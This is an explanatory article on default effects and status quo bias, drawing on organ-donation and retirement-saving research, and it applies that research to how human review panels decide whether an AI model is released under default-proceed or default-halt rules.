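# Default effects and status quo bias in decisions to release AI models

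## What is the default at a release gate?

A release gate is a point in the development or rollout of an AI model at which a person or body can stop or delay the next step, such as a public launch or giving the developer's own staff access. Every gate has a default, which is whatever happens if the people entitled to decide do nothing. Behavioral researchers have studied defaults for decades, mainly in areas such as organ donation and retirement saving, and have often found that more people end up with an option when it is the default. There is little direct evidence on people who review AI releases, so most claims about how defaults affect them are inferred from other kinds of decisions.

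Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Friday and has given the test results to a panel of five reviewers. The company could adopt *default proceed*, under which the model launches unless the panel objects, or *default halt*, under which the model stays inside the company until the panel approves it. The panel has the same power under either rule. If the reviewers agree by Thursday that the model is safe, it launches, and if they agree that it is dangerous, it does not launch.

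The choice of rule matters when the panel produces no decision. Suppose one reviewer is ill, two are still reading, and the other two have doubts but have not raised an objection, which is a reviewer's formal act to stop or delay a release. The panel's inaction releases the model under default proceed and delays it under default halt.

A company can also try to do without a default by requiring an *active decision*, in which the reviewers must state a choice, "release" or "hold", and nobody may treat their silence as either. But if the reviewers haven't answered by the planned release date, the model will still be either public or not, so an active decision works only if someone can make them answer.

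The *default effect* is how much making an option the default changes how often people choose it. In a hypothetical case, if panels let through 90 of 100 models under default proceed and 70 of 100 comparable models under default halt, the default effect is 20 percentage points. This difference doesn't show whether the panels made mistakes, or under which rule.

### Formal and practical defaults

The *formal default* is what should happen under the written rule if no one says anything, which can differ from the *practical default*, what actually happens in that case.

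A release gate's formal default can be to halt while its practical default is to proceed. Suppose a company's policy requires the panel's written approval before any launch. On Monday the launch manager emails the panel a summary of the tests and says she will assume everyone is content unless she hears otherwise by Thursday. Nobody replies, so she enters the approval in the system herself, and the model launches on Friday.

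A mismatch between policy and practice is worse than an ordinary default of proceeding if the reviewers don't know about it. A reviewer who has read only the policy may stay quiet because she believes her silence holds the model back. Finding a gate's actual default requires checking what happened when the panel failed to answer in the past.

### The default and the status quo

*Status quo bias* is a preference for the present state beyond what its merits justify. Writers often treat the status quo and the default as the same thing. The economist Mark Dean, for example, defines status quo bias as a greater tendency to choose an alternative "because it is the status quo, or default option". Treating them as the same does no harm in many everyday decisions, because doing nothing leaves things as they are. An employee who ignores the annual letter about health insurance keeps the plan she already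 has.

At a release gate, the default can differ from the status quo. Before launch, the status quo is that nobody outside the company can use the model. Under default proceed, the model ships unless someone objects, so a reviewer who is attached to the status quo would lean towards objecting, while a reviewer who is inclined to do nothing would let the model ship. Under default halt, both inclinations keep the model unreleased.

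Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested whether people more strongly prefer inaction or the status quo, using scenarios in which a change would occur unless someone acted. Subjects preferred inaction even when it brought the change about, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action, whether or not the action preserved the status quo. A separate task that required no action showed no status quo bias. Ritov and Baron concluded that what looks like attachment to the status quo is at least partly *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. If reviewers resemble these subjects, then under default proceed their wish to leave things alone would mostly favor release. This is an inference from hypothetical scenarios unrelated to AI.

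Even specialists have trouble separating the status quo from the default in an experiment. *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making* (Chambers, 2023) contains the peer reviews of a study plan by Yam and Feldman, who argue that a 2011 experiment on light bulbs had presented status quo bias as a default effect. In that experiment's scenario, one kind of bulb was already installed, which made it the status quo. Yam and Feldman planned to vary the installed bulb and the default separately. In the first version of their plan, the default was the starting position of a slider on which subjects marked their preference. One reviewer objected that a preference is not a choice, so the default belongs in the question about what the subject will do.

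In a staged rollout, each completed stage becomes the new status quo. The table follows a hypothetical model from its first launch, which reaches 1% of customers, to a proposal to withdraw it.

| Decision before the panel | Status quo | Result if the panel is silent | Does silence preserve the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to 1% of customers, default proceed | No customer has the model | 1% of customers get it | No |
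| Launch to 1% of customers, default halt | No customer has the model | No customer gets it | Yes |
| Expansion to all customers, default proceed | 1% of customers have it | All customers get it | No |
| Withdrawal after full release | All customers have it | All customers keep it | Yes |

Before the first launch, a reviewer with doubts can at least appeal to the status quo, since the model is unreleased. Once every customer has the model, removing it requires action and changes the status quo.

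### The original experiments and their replication

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first controlled experiments on status quo bias. In one questionnaire, 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, answered hypothetical decision questions that each had several versions. In the neutral version of an investment question, students imagined they had inherited money and chose among several investments. In a status quo version, they imagined they had inherited a portfolio with much of the money already in one of those investments, and were told that the costs of changing it were insignificant. No student saw two versions of the same question, so the comparison is between groups.

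In one question, subjects chose among four ways to divide a safety commission's budget between cars and highways. In the neutral version, which presented no split as the current one, 18% chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to highways. When 70–30 was the current split, 52% chose it, compared with 16% when another split was current. This is one of the larger gaps in the data. Across all the questions, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo in 46 of 66 cases. The gap between status quo and alternative was statistically significant at the fairly lenient 10% level in 31 of 54 cases.

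Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers into two equations. Let $N$ be the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, $S$ the share when that option is the status quo, and $A$ the share when a different option is the status quo. Then, approximately,

$$S = 0.17 + 0.83N, \qquad A = 0.83N.$$

With two equally popular options, the status quo gets about 59% and its rival 41%. With four, it gets roughly 38% and each rival about 21%, so its relative lead grows with the number of alternatives. Being the status quo raises an option's share from $N$, the share of people who would have chosen it anyway, to $S$, a gain of $S - N = 0.17(1 - N)$. The gain is about 15 points when $N$ is 10% and about 3 points when $N$ is 80%. If defaults at a release gate work similarly, a default of release should matter little when nearly every reviewer favors release on the evidence, and a good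 deal more when few do.

These numbers don't carry over directly to release gates, because subjects had to tick a box whichever option they wanted, and no option took effect if they did nothing. The questionnaire measured the effect of describing an option as the current arrangement, which is narrower than the effect of a default.

Another part of the questionnaire is relevant to staged rollouts because the subjects created the status quo themselves. They chose a fleet of aircraft for an airline in year one and again in year two, with a good economic forecast in one year and a bad one in the other. Switching was free. In the clearest version, 87% of subjects who began with the good forecast chose a large fleet, but only 66% of those who began with the bad forecast chose one once the forecast turned good. A panel that has approved one stage of a rollout might likewise judge the next stage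 partly by its own earlier approval. The evidence for this is mixed, though, since only two of the four versions of the airline test found a statistically significant effect.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices by Harvard University employees, who could change health plans every year and had gained new options during the 1980s. Long-standing employees chose differently from new colleagues of the same age, though their choices should have been similar if everyone was choosing afresh each year. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 12% of recent enrollees. At ages 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%. Only 3 to 4% of enrollees switched plans in a typical year, about a tenth of the rate needed to bring the two groups close together. Some of the gap may reflect a sensible wish to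 keep a familiar doctor, which Blue Cross/Blue Shield allowed. When a cheaper version of the same plan appeared, 466 members moved to it within a year.

The pension data are weaker evidence of status quo bias. Once a year, university staff in the TIAA and CREF retirement funds could change the split of their future contributions between bonds and stocks at no cost, and fewer than 2.5% did so in a given year. But new participants divided their money in much the same way as existing ones, so there was little sign that existing participants were stuck with choices they would no longer make.

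In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four questions from the questionnaire in two preregistered online experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They calculated that the original groups had been too small to give reliable estimates for single options. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, the investment portfolio and a choice between college jobs, with effects similar to or larger than the original ones, but largely did not reappear in the question about the color of a new car. They tested only the wording of scenarios, so their result does not extend to cases like the airline question, in which people had actually made the earlier choice.

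In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020) also found strong evidence of status quo bias, using a different design in which each laboratory subject made a single choice among two or three money lotteries. The effect was large enough that, taking the subjects together, some switched from avoiding risk to seeking it.

### When staying with the default is a bias

People can have good reasons to keep the status quo. Switching may require money or effort, and so may working out whether to switch. Someone who has already analyzed a decision carefully may reasonably keep to the result until circumstances change. Similarly, in *choosing to search choice with a default option*, only people whose expected net benefit from searching exceeds the value of the default will begin to search. A default may also carry information, since whoever set it may have known something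 relevant.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser warned that "status quo inertia is not itself evidence of status quo bias". In the airline test, most subjects kept the same fleet for both years, but some of them may have preferred that fleet in both good and bad conditions. The evidence for bias had to come from comparing subjects who faced the same forecast but had different histories.

In the replication, the bias was strongest in the budget question, where a subject could suppose the commission had good reason for its current split. It was weakest for car color, where switching has almost no downside and most people know what they like. Xiao and colleagues offer explanations along these lines but could not test them. So the status quo fairly clearly affects choices, but it is less clear how much of that effect is error.

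If a panel working under default proceed objects to 2 models in 100, it is not necessarily biased, because the other 98 may have been fine. An experiment to show bias would have to give comparable panels the same test results, assign each panel's default rule by lot, tell the reviewers it was assigned that way, and make stopping a model as easy as approving it. If release rates still differed, the cause could not be the models' merits, the effort involved, or reviewers taking the rule as a recommendation. The experiment still would not show which rule led to the wrong decisions, because panels might release too much under default proceed or hold back too much under default halt. Deciding between these would require a separate standard, such as what similar panels choose when they have no default, or how the models turn out after release.

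## How large are default effects, and have the famous findings held up?

Defaults often have a large effect on the choice recorded for a person and a much smaller effect on the eventual outcome. Organ donation and retirement saving, the two best-known examples, both show this pattern. The original findings about recorded choices have mostly held up, but later research supports weaker claims about actual donations and savings.

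### Organ donation: consent on paper

Countries use two main rules for organ donation after death. Under *opt-in* (explicit consent), people are donors only if they agree. Under *opt-out* (presumed consent), every adult is a potential donor unless they refuse. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment, first published in 2003, in which 161 people said whether they would be donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors by default, and a second imagined a state where they were. Both could change their status with a mouse click. A third group had no default and had to choose. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

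Effort can't explain much of this 40-point default effect, since switching took one click. The opt-out result did not differ significantly from the 79% who agreed to donate when there was no default, which suggests that most of these people favored donation and that the opt-in rule kept many of them from saying so. But the question was hypothetical. In *Don't Take ‘No’ For An Answer*, Kessler and Roth (2014) found that real registration rates fell in California after the state replaced an opt-in question with one that asked people to make an active choice. In a separate experiment, also on real registration decisions, an active choice did not increase registrations. The 79% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people do when a state asks them to register.

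Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries by what they called the *effective consent rate*, which was the share of people who had signed up in opt-in countries and the share who had not refused in opt-out countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) puts the averages at about 15% for the four opt-in countries and 98% for the seven opt-out countries. The highest opt-in country was nearly 60 points below the lowest opt-out country.

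Most of this gap comes from the people who did nothing. In a country where 15% of adults sign a form saying yes, 2% sign a form saying no, and 83% sign nothing, the effective consent rate would be 15% under opt-in and 98% under opt-out, even if everyone behaved the same way under both rules. The comparison shows that a default determines the recorded status of many people, but not how many of them want to donate.

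Popular accounts have confused consent rates with willingness to donate organs and with actual donations. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, called the chart of consent rates misleading as the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely had presented it. Ariely said the chart showed the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs", in a passage that Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes as an example of the confusion. He then spoke of different levels of organ donations. In an opt-out country, though, the consent rate includes everyone who has never thought about the subject.

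Johnson and Goldstein also looked at actual donations. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and controlling for transplant facilities, education and religion, they estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, a rise of 16.3%. They also cited Gimbel and colleagues, who found a larger difference, 10.8 against 16.9, in a single year and a wider set of countries that included more of Eastern Europe. So even in the original work, a gap of more than 80 percentage points in recorded consent came with a fairly modest difference in donor rates.

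### What happened when countries switched

Comparing countries with different organ donation rules is a weak test of default effects. The countries also differ in their hospitals, religions and road deaths, and researchers can control for only some of these differences, so results have varied. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?* and concluded that presumed consent (an opt-out rule) is one factor among many, along with, for example, investment in procuring and transplanting organs. A more recent comparison of OECD countries, which Dallacker and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in deceased donors between opt-out and opt-in rules.

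A better test compares the same country before and after it switches to opt-out organ donation. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using data up to 2022. They modeled the odds that a member of the population would become a deceased donor in a given year, allowing each country its own starting level and yearly trend. They estimated whether those odds shifted once opt-out was in force, adjusting separately for the pandemic years.

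The odds of donation grew by about 2.7% a year regardless of the rule. The switch itself was associated with a 1.67% fall in the odds, but the 95% interval ran from a 6.58% fall to a 3.51% rise, so there was no clear change. Dallacker and colleagues compared how well the model predicted the data with and without the change in policy. Their result works out to roughly 160 to 1 in favor of the model without it. This ratio depends on how large an effect the model allows for in advance, but halving or doubling that allowance did not change their conclusion. They also found no sign that donations began to grow faster after the switch, as they might if a new rule took time to work.

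This is good evidence against a large average effect, but only 5 of 39 opt-out countries had usable data. The model also had no comparison group of countries that kept opt-in, so it relied on each country's earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the switch. If something else held donations back around the same time, the model could have missed a real benefit.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, did have a comparison group. They studied 24 countries between 2000 and 2023, counting the nations of the United Kingdom separately. Six switched to opt-out (Argentina, England, the Netherlands, Scotland, the Slovak Republic and Wales) and 18 kept opt-in. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes instead of levels. If donors rise by 3 per million in a country that switches and by 2 per million in similar countries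 that don't, the estimated effect of the switch is 1 per million.

They estimated that switching added 1.21 deceased donors per million people per year, about 7%. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12, so the result was not statistically significant. The interval also includes the extra 2.3 donors per million that Johnson and Goldstein found. Dallacker and colleagues' narrower interval excludes a gain that large, if their model is right. Together, the two analyses are compatible with a small benefit, perhaps only in some countries (donations rose in Wales, for instance), but not with one on the scale of the gap in recorded consent.

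Güntürkün and colleagues found a clearer change in living donation, which the opt-out policy did not target. The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, with an interval from 0.55 to 8.63. The combined number of living and deceased donors fell by 3.38 per million, which was not significant. They called the drop in living donors *crowding out* and attributed it partly to a belief that opt-out had already solved the shortage. In four further studies, using surveys and randomized experiments, they linked opt-out to a stronger belief that supply was sufficient and to less willingness to give an organ to a friend or stranger while alive.

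The size of the fall in living donors is less certain than its direction. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants. The comparison group accounts for disruption that all the countries shared, but not for any extra disruption in the countries that switched. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the decline appeared in every country that switched and held up in their other checks.

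### From consent to donation

Changing the default can greatly increase recorded consent to organ donation but barely increase donations, because donation also depends on circumstances and other people's decisions that the default doesn't directly change. A possible donor usually has to die in a hospital, in a way that leaves the organs usable. Staff have to recognize that donation is possible, someone has to talk to the family, and a surgical team has to be available.

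Families matter most in organ donation because doctors in many countries, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, need the agreement of the next of kin even under opt-out. Hospitals can follow the dead person's clear wishes or the relatives' firm view, so the legal default decides the case only when nobody has expressed a preference, which Dallacker and colleagues describe as rare. They cite a scenario analysis in which changing the default alone raised organ recovery by 0% to 5% when hospitals respected families' wishes. Johnson and Goldstein also noted in 2004 that the final result often depends on relatives.

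An opt-out default can even make the family's decision harder. A name on an opt-in register means that the person signed up, whereas the absence of a refusal under opt-out may mean that the person agreed or had never heard of the rule. Many people don't discuss donation with their relatives, as the Max Planck Society points out in *Organ donation*, its summary of the five-country study, so a family may have no other evidence of what the person wanted. Experiments that Dallacker and colleagues cite found that people see presumed consent as a weaker sign of a wish to donate than a stated choice. Relatives who are unsure are more likely to refuse. In the scenario analysis, family involvement raised organ recovery under opt-in, where relatives can say yes for someone who never signed up, and lowered it under opt-out.

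Spain has the highest organ donation rate in the world and is the usual example of opt-out working, but its donations did not start to rise until ten years after it introduced opt-out in 1979. Researchers have credited the rise to other changes, such as training programs and a network of transplant coordinators.

Car insurance makes a useful contrast because a driver's recorded choice determines her legal rights after a crash without anyone else intervening. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue and a more expensive one with a full right to sue. According to Johnson and Goldstein, 79% of New Jersey drivers had the limited right, which was the default there, while 70% of Pennsylvania drivers had the full right, which was the default in that state. The two populations may have differed, but in a related experiment 53% of people chose the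 full right when it was the default and 23% when it was not.

### Retirement saving: enrollment and wealth

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees fund from their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Under *automatic enrollment*, the employer signs them up at a set contribution rate, and they can change the rate or opt out.

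In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known study of automatic enrollment in retirement savings plans. At the large American company they studied, automatic enrollment raised participation from 37% to 86% among employees who had worked there for between 3 and 15 months, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a summary that Madrian co-wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had changed nothing about their plan by the time the researchers observed them.

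This finding has held up well at other companies. At several large employers, automatic enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months and by 31 to 34 points after three years. By comparison, when one employer with automatic enrollment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by only 8 points. The default contribution rate matters too. One company raised its default from 3% to 6% of pay. After 15 to 24 months, 28% of employees under the old default were contributing 3% of pay, compared with 4% of employees under the new one. A low default can therefore lead some people to save less than they otherwise would.

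Participation is only a step towards having money in retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimated how much wealth automatic policies add in the long run. They studied nine companies that introduced such policies between 2005 and 2011 for new employees only. This let them compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same account balance by the time the person left, after subtracting any cash withdrawn.

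Four of the companies introduced automatic enrollment alone. Beshears and colleagues show that their estimate of its effect at these companies shrinks as they account for more factors.

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, as a percentage of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year of employment | 2.2 |
| Contributions over the first five years | 1.8 |
| The above, less employer contributions that people lose by leaving early | 1.5 |
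| The above, less cash that people withdraw on leaving | 0.6 |

The first drop happens because some employees without automatic enrollment always meant to join and do so in their second or third year. The second comes from rules that let employees keep all of their employer's contributions only if they stay for a certain time. Job changes are frequent enough for this to matter. Among savings plans with automatic features run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 29% of new employees had left their employer within a year and 52% within three.

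Withdrawals reduce the effect of automatic enrollment on savings the most. Employees who left a job took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Automatic enrollment creates many small accounts, which people are more likely to cash out. Employers can also close accounts that hold less than $1,000 and pay out the money unless the employee asks to move it elsewhere. Among employees who left with money in their accounts, the share of the balance cashed out was 9 percentage points higher for those who had joined under an automatic policy.

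*Automatic escalation*, which raises the contribution rate every year unless the employee declines, had an even smaller effect. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues estimated that adding it to automatic enrollment increased saving by 0.2% of income, down from 0.3% in the August 2024 version. The newer estimate was based on only two companies. Earlier researchers had reported that about 85% of employees accepted escalation when it was the default, but they had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. When Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually went up in a wider set of 21 companies, they found that 43% of employees escalated on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Many of the increases would have happened anyway, since employees without escalation also raised their contributions over time.

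These estimates rest on few companies and on the assumption that people who leave move to an employer with the same kind of plan and behave as before. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance of escalation was higher in Vanguard's data, at around 60%. When they assumed that rate and, generously, that none of the extra increases would have happened otherwise, the effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income. The direction of the correction seems right, because large outside data sets also show people cashing out accounts and losing employer contributions.

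Employees may fund some of the remaining gain by borrowing. Britain phased in automatic enrollment for small employers on randomly assigned dates, which let Beshears and colleagues measure the effect of enrollment on debt. Each month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found little effect on debt, but it was too small to rule out an effect of this size.

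A policymaker who looked only at participation would have thought automatic enrollment achieved much more than it did. That doesn't mean it harmed anyone, since a person between jobs may need the cash more now than at 65.

### How large is the average effect?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. The comparisons came from laboratory and field studies in areas ranging from health to shopping. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after adjusting for some results coming from the same study or article.

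Cohen's *d* puts results measured in different units on one scale. For an amount, such as dollars donated, it is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{opt-out}} - \bar{x}_{\text{opt-in}}}{s}.$$

If the amounts follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 puts the average person in the opt-out group above about 75% of the opt-in group. For a yes-or-no choice, researchers can convert the shares who say yes, $p$, with the formula

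$$d = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{opt-out}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{opt-in}}}.$$

On this scale, Johnson and Goldstein's online result, 82% against 42%, is a *d* of about 0.86. A *d* of 0.68 could mean a rise from 33% to 67%, or from 80% to 98%, because the same *d* corresponds to fewer percentage points when most people would choose the option anyway. Across the 38 comparisons with yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

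Results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, 10 found no significant effect, and 2 found that people chose the option less often when it was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. In one of the two reversals, parents decided whether their sons should be vaccinated against human papillomavirus. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that 75% said yes when they had to opt in and 52% when they had to opt out.

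Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for features that predict where defaults work best. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, though the evidence for the second difference was weaker. They found no reliable difference between laboratory and field studies, or between choices that benefited the chooser and choices that benefited others. Two people outside the research team also rated each study's design. By their ratings, effects were larger when the default looked like a recommendation or like something the person already had. Ease of switching made no measurable difference, but few studies had varied it and the ratings were rough. Even with all these features in the model, over 90% of the variation in results reflected differences between studies, so the average of 27 points is not much help in predicting what a default will do in a new setting.

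Publication bias could also distort the average. If journals reject studies that find no effect, or researchers never submit them, the published studies will exaggerate the effect. One sign would be an excess of small studies with large effects, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for such an excess and found none. When they used a method that fills in apparently missing studies, it added eight with larger effects than average, which raised *d* to 0.80. They suggest these studies may be missing because researchers don't bother to publish another demonstration of something everyone believes.

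Taking the higher figure literally would be a mistake. These methods rely on asymmetry in the results and, as Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge, work poorly when the true effects vary as much as they do here. The tests also cannot detect whether researchers tended to try defaults where they expected them to work. The average itself describes what people chose, or the amounts they gave or invested, and the work on organ donation and pensions shows that these can be far from the eventual result.

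### Does more time shrink the effect?

White and colleagues thought that the time people have to decide might explain some of the variation in default effects. They gave people an extra 10 cents for completing a task and asked whether they would donate it to charity, with either donating or keeping it as the default. In three experiments, they randomly gave people either two seconds or unlimited time to choose.

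In the largest experiment by White and colleagues, which was preregistered and included 637 Americans, the default had a big effect on people who had two seconds to decide. With unlimited time, 66% donated when donating was the default and 64% when it was not. Pooling all their experiments, including unpublished pilots, White and colleagues estimated that making donation the default raised the donation rate by 45 percentage points when time was short (from 33% to 78%) and by 10 points when it was not (from 51% to 61%).

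The two-second limit makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who wants to switch but doesn't click in time ends up with the default without having chosen it. In the largest experiment, the effect was stronger among people who did not know about the limit (65 points, against 46 for those who did), which is what would happen if some of them ran out of time. White and colleagues doubt this explanation, because people under time pressure did not report being less able to answer. They think people who knew about the limit may instead have corrected for the default's influence. Under either explanation, the experiments show that short deadlines increase the default's effect on the recorded answer.

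Even people given unlimited time decided quickly in these experiments. In the two smaller time-limit experiments, people without a limit took about six seconds on average to make a decision worth 10 cents. Two earlier studies compared longer decision times and found no effect of time. In one, on light bulbs, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute. In the other, on hotel amenities, both groups took close to five minutes.

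Retirement saving is a stronger counterexample. Employees had months to change their enrollment, and the default still moved participation by around 50 percentage points. This is probably because people who have more time to decide don't necessarily spend more time deciding. An employee can have a year to decide about her pension and spend less than ten minutes on it. Similarly, a release panel could have two weeks to read test results and not open them until the last afternoon, so a longer deadline alone may do little to weaken a default.

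### What carries over to a release gate

At a release gate, the recorded decision is whether the panel approved, objected or did not answer, and the final outcome is whether people can use the model. No AI reviewers took part in the studies above, so applying them here is an inference, but they suggest that a default could change the recorded decision much more than it changes what gets released.

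The size of the difference between the two defaults would depend on who acts after the panel. Under default proceed, a launch can go ahead if the panel doesn't respond, much as New Jersey drivers who did nothing ended up with a limited right to sue. Under default halt, managers who still want to launch can ask the panel again or appeal to an executive. The executive may give less weight to an unanswered request than to a written objection, just as relatives give less weight to presumed consent than to a stated wish.

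In the earlier hypothetical, panels let through 90 of 100 models under default proceed and 70 under default halt. If managers chase up the missing answers and get 15 more of the halted models approved within a month, the default effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. Most of the delayed models have caught up, like employees who join a pension plan in their second year. Whether the default achieved anything then depends on whether the company used the month for further testing, which might have found a fault, or left the models idle.

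The crowding out of living donors suggests another possible side effect. Staff who know that a model can't launch without the panel's approval may assume the panel will catch any problem and put less effort into their own checks. A company would not notice this drop in effort if it measured only how many models the panel held back.

Default effects fade only where people can reverse them. Automatic enrollment lost much of its long-run effect because employees could later withdraw the money. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, although users will already have had access to it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. A launch that went ahead because the panel didn't reply would then be permanent, while a delay for the same reason could end whenever the panel replied.

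## Why do people stay with the default?

People stay with a default for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same decision. They may put off the effort of switching, or take the default as advice from whoever set it. They may also see the default as something they already have and would lose by switching. And they may expect to feel worse about a bad result they caused by acting than about one they let happen.

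The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. It also affects whether the default effect is a problem. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that the best policy depends on whether people who stay are making a mistake or acting on a preference that deserves weight, such as not wanting to spend an evening on forms. If they are acting on such a preference, a good default is one that few people need to leave, but if they are making a mistake, it may be better to get them to choose for themselves. We can't tell which is true from the number of people who stay, because it could be the same in both cases.

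Researchers can separate the causes by setting up a decision in which one of them can't operate and checking whether the default effect survives.

### Effort

Switching takes effort, because a person has to work out which alternative she wants and then make the change, by filling in a form or calling an office. Working out what she wants can be the harder part. At two large employers, Beshears and colleagues tested a form that let employees join the retirement plan by ticking one box, with a preselected contribution rate and mix of investments. Participation among employees who had not yet joined rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months.

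When a choice is complicated, nearly everyone may stay with the default. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* examines public drug insurance for older Americans on low incomes. When people's default changed from one year to the next for reasons outside their control, 96% followed the new default. Attachment to the previous arrangement is a poor explanation, since they accepted a change.

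Caplin and Martin argue in *Defaults and Attention* that a high-quality default gives people an incentive to accept it without paying attention to the choice. Their experiment, which used decision time as a rough measure of attention, supported this. A default that is usually right may therefore receive little scrutiny when it is wrong.

Still, the effort of switching often looks too small to explain how many people stay with the default. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) cites a calculation by the economist Stefano DellaVigna about a worker who earns $40,000 and whose employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves. By staying at a default of saving nothing, she could give up $1,200 in employer contributions, which is more than most people would knowingly pay to avoid filling in a form.

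### Putting it off

A small inconvenience can have a large effect if people keep putting it off. Economists often explain this by *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over anything later. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when April 1 comes, most people would rather put the work off.

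The same idea explains why someone might never get around to leaving a default. Let $c$ be the effort of switching, which a person feels on the day she switches, and let $v$ be the loss from each day of delay, which she feels later. She counts anything later at a fraction $\beta$ of its full weight, so a $\beta$ of 1 means she has no present bias. If she switches today, the effort counts in full. If she leaves it until tomorrow, both the effort and the loss lie in the future, so together they count as $\beta(c + v)$. She acts today only if

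$$c \le \beta(c + v).$$

Suppose $c = 10$, $v = 2$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Waiting feels like a burden of $0.8 \times 12 = 9.6$, which is less than the burden of 10 from switching now, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. Without present bias, waiting would count as 12 and she would switch at once.

Now suppose she can switch only between Monday and Friday. Switching on Monday would bring a later benefit of 20, and each day of delay reduces this by 2, to 12 on Friday. The table shows how she values her options each day.

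| Day | Switch today | Plan to switch tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6.0 | 0.8 × (18 − 10) = 6.4 |
| Tuesday | 0.8 × 18 − 10 = 4.4 | 0.8 × (16 − 10) = 4.8 |
| Wednesday | 0.8 × 16 − 10 = 2.8 | 0.8 × (14 − 10) = 3.2 |
| Thursday | 0.8 × 14 − 10 = 1.2 | 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 1.6 |
| Friday | 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4 | Not possible |

From Monday to Thursday, switching tomorrow looks slightly better to her than switching today. On Friday, the benefit of 12 counts as only 9.6, which is less than the effort of 10, so she lets the chance lapse. Yet the benefit was greater than the effort every day, and on Thursday she still thought switching on Friday was worthwhile.

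In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a person who has waited until the last period must act then, so the lapse on Friday is an addition to their model. Blumenstock and colleagues adapted the model to a savings account whose holders never have to switch, which makes a lapse possible.

The example also depends on the person believing, every day, that she will act tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person *naive*. A *sophisticated* person has the same present bias but predicts her own behavior correctly. She knows she would let the chance lapse on Friday, so she would act on Thursday if she had not already. On Wednesday she would wait, knowing she would act the next day. So on Tuesday she can either switch now, which she values at 4.4, or end up switching on Thursday, which she values at 3.2. She switches on Tuesday and loses one day's benefit, whereas the naive person loses the entire benefit.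 O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the effort of a task comes before its reward, even a very small present bias can seriously harm naive people but does little harm to sophisticated ones.

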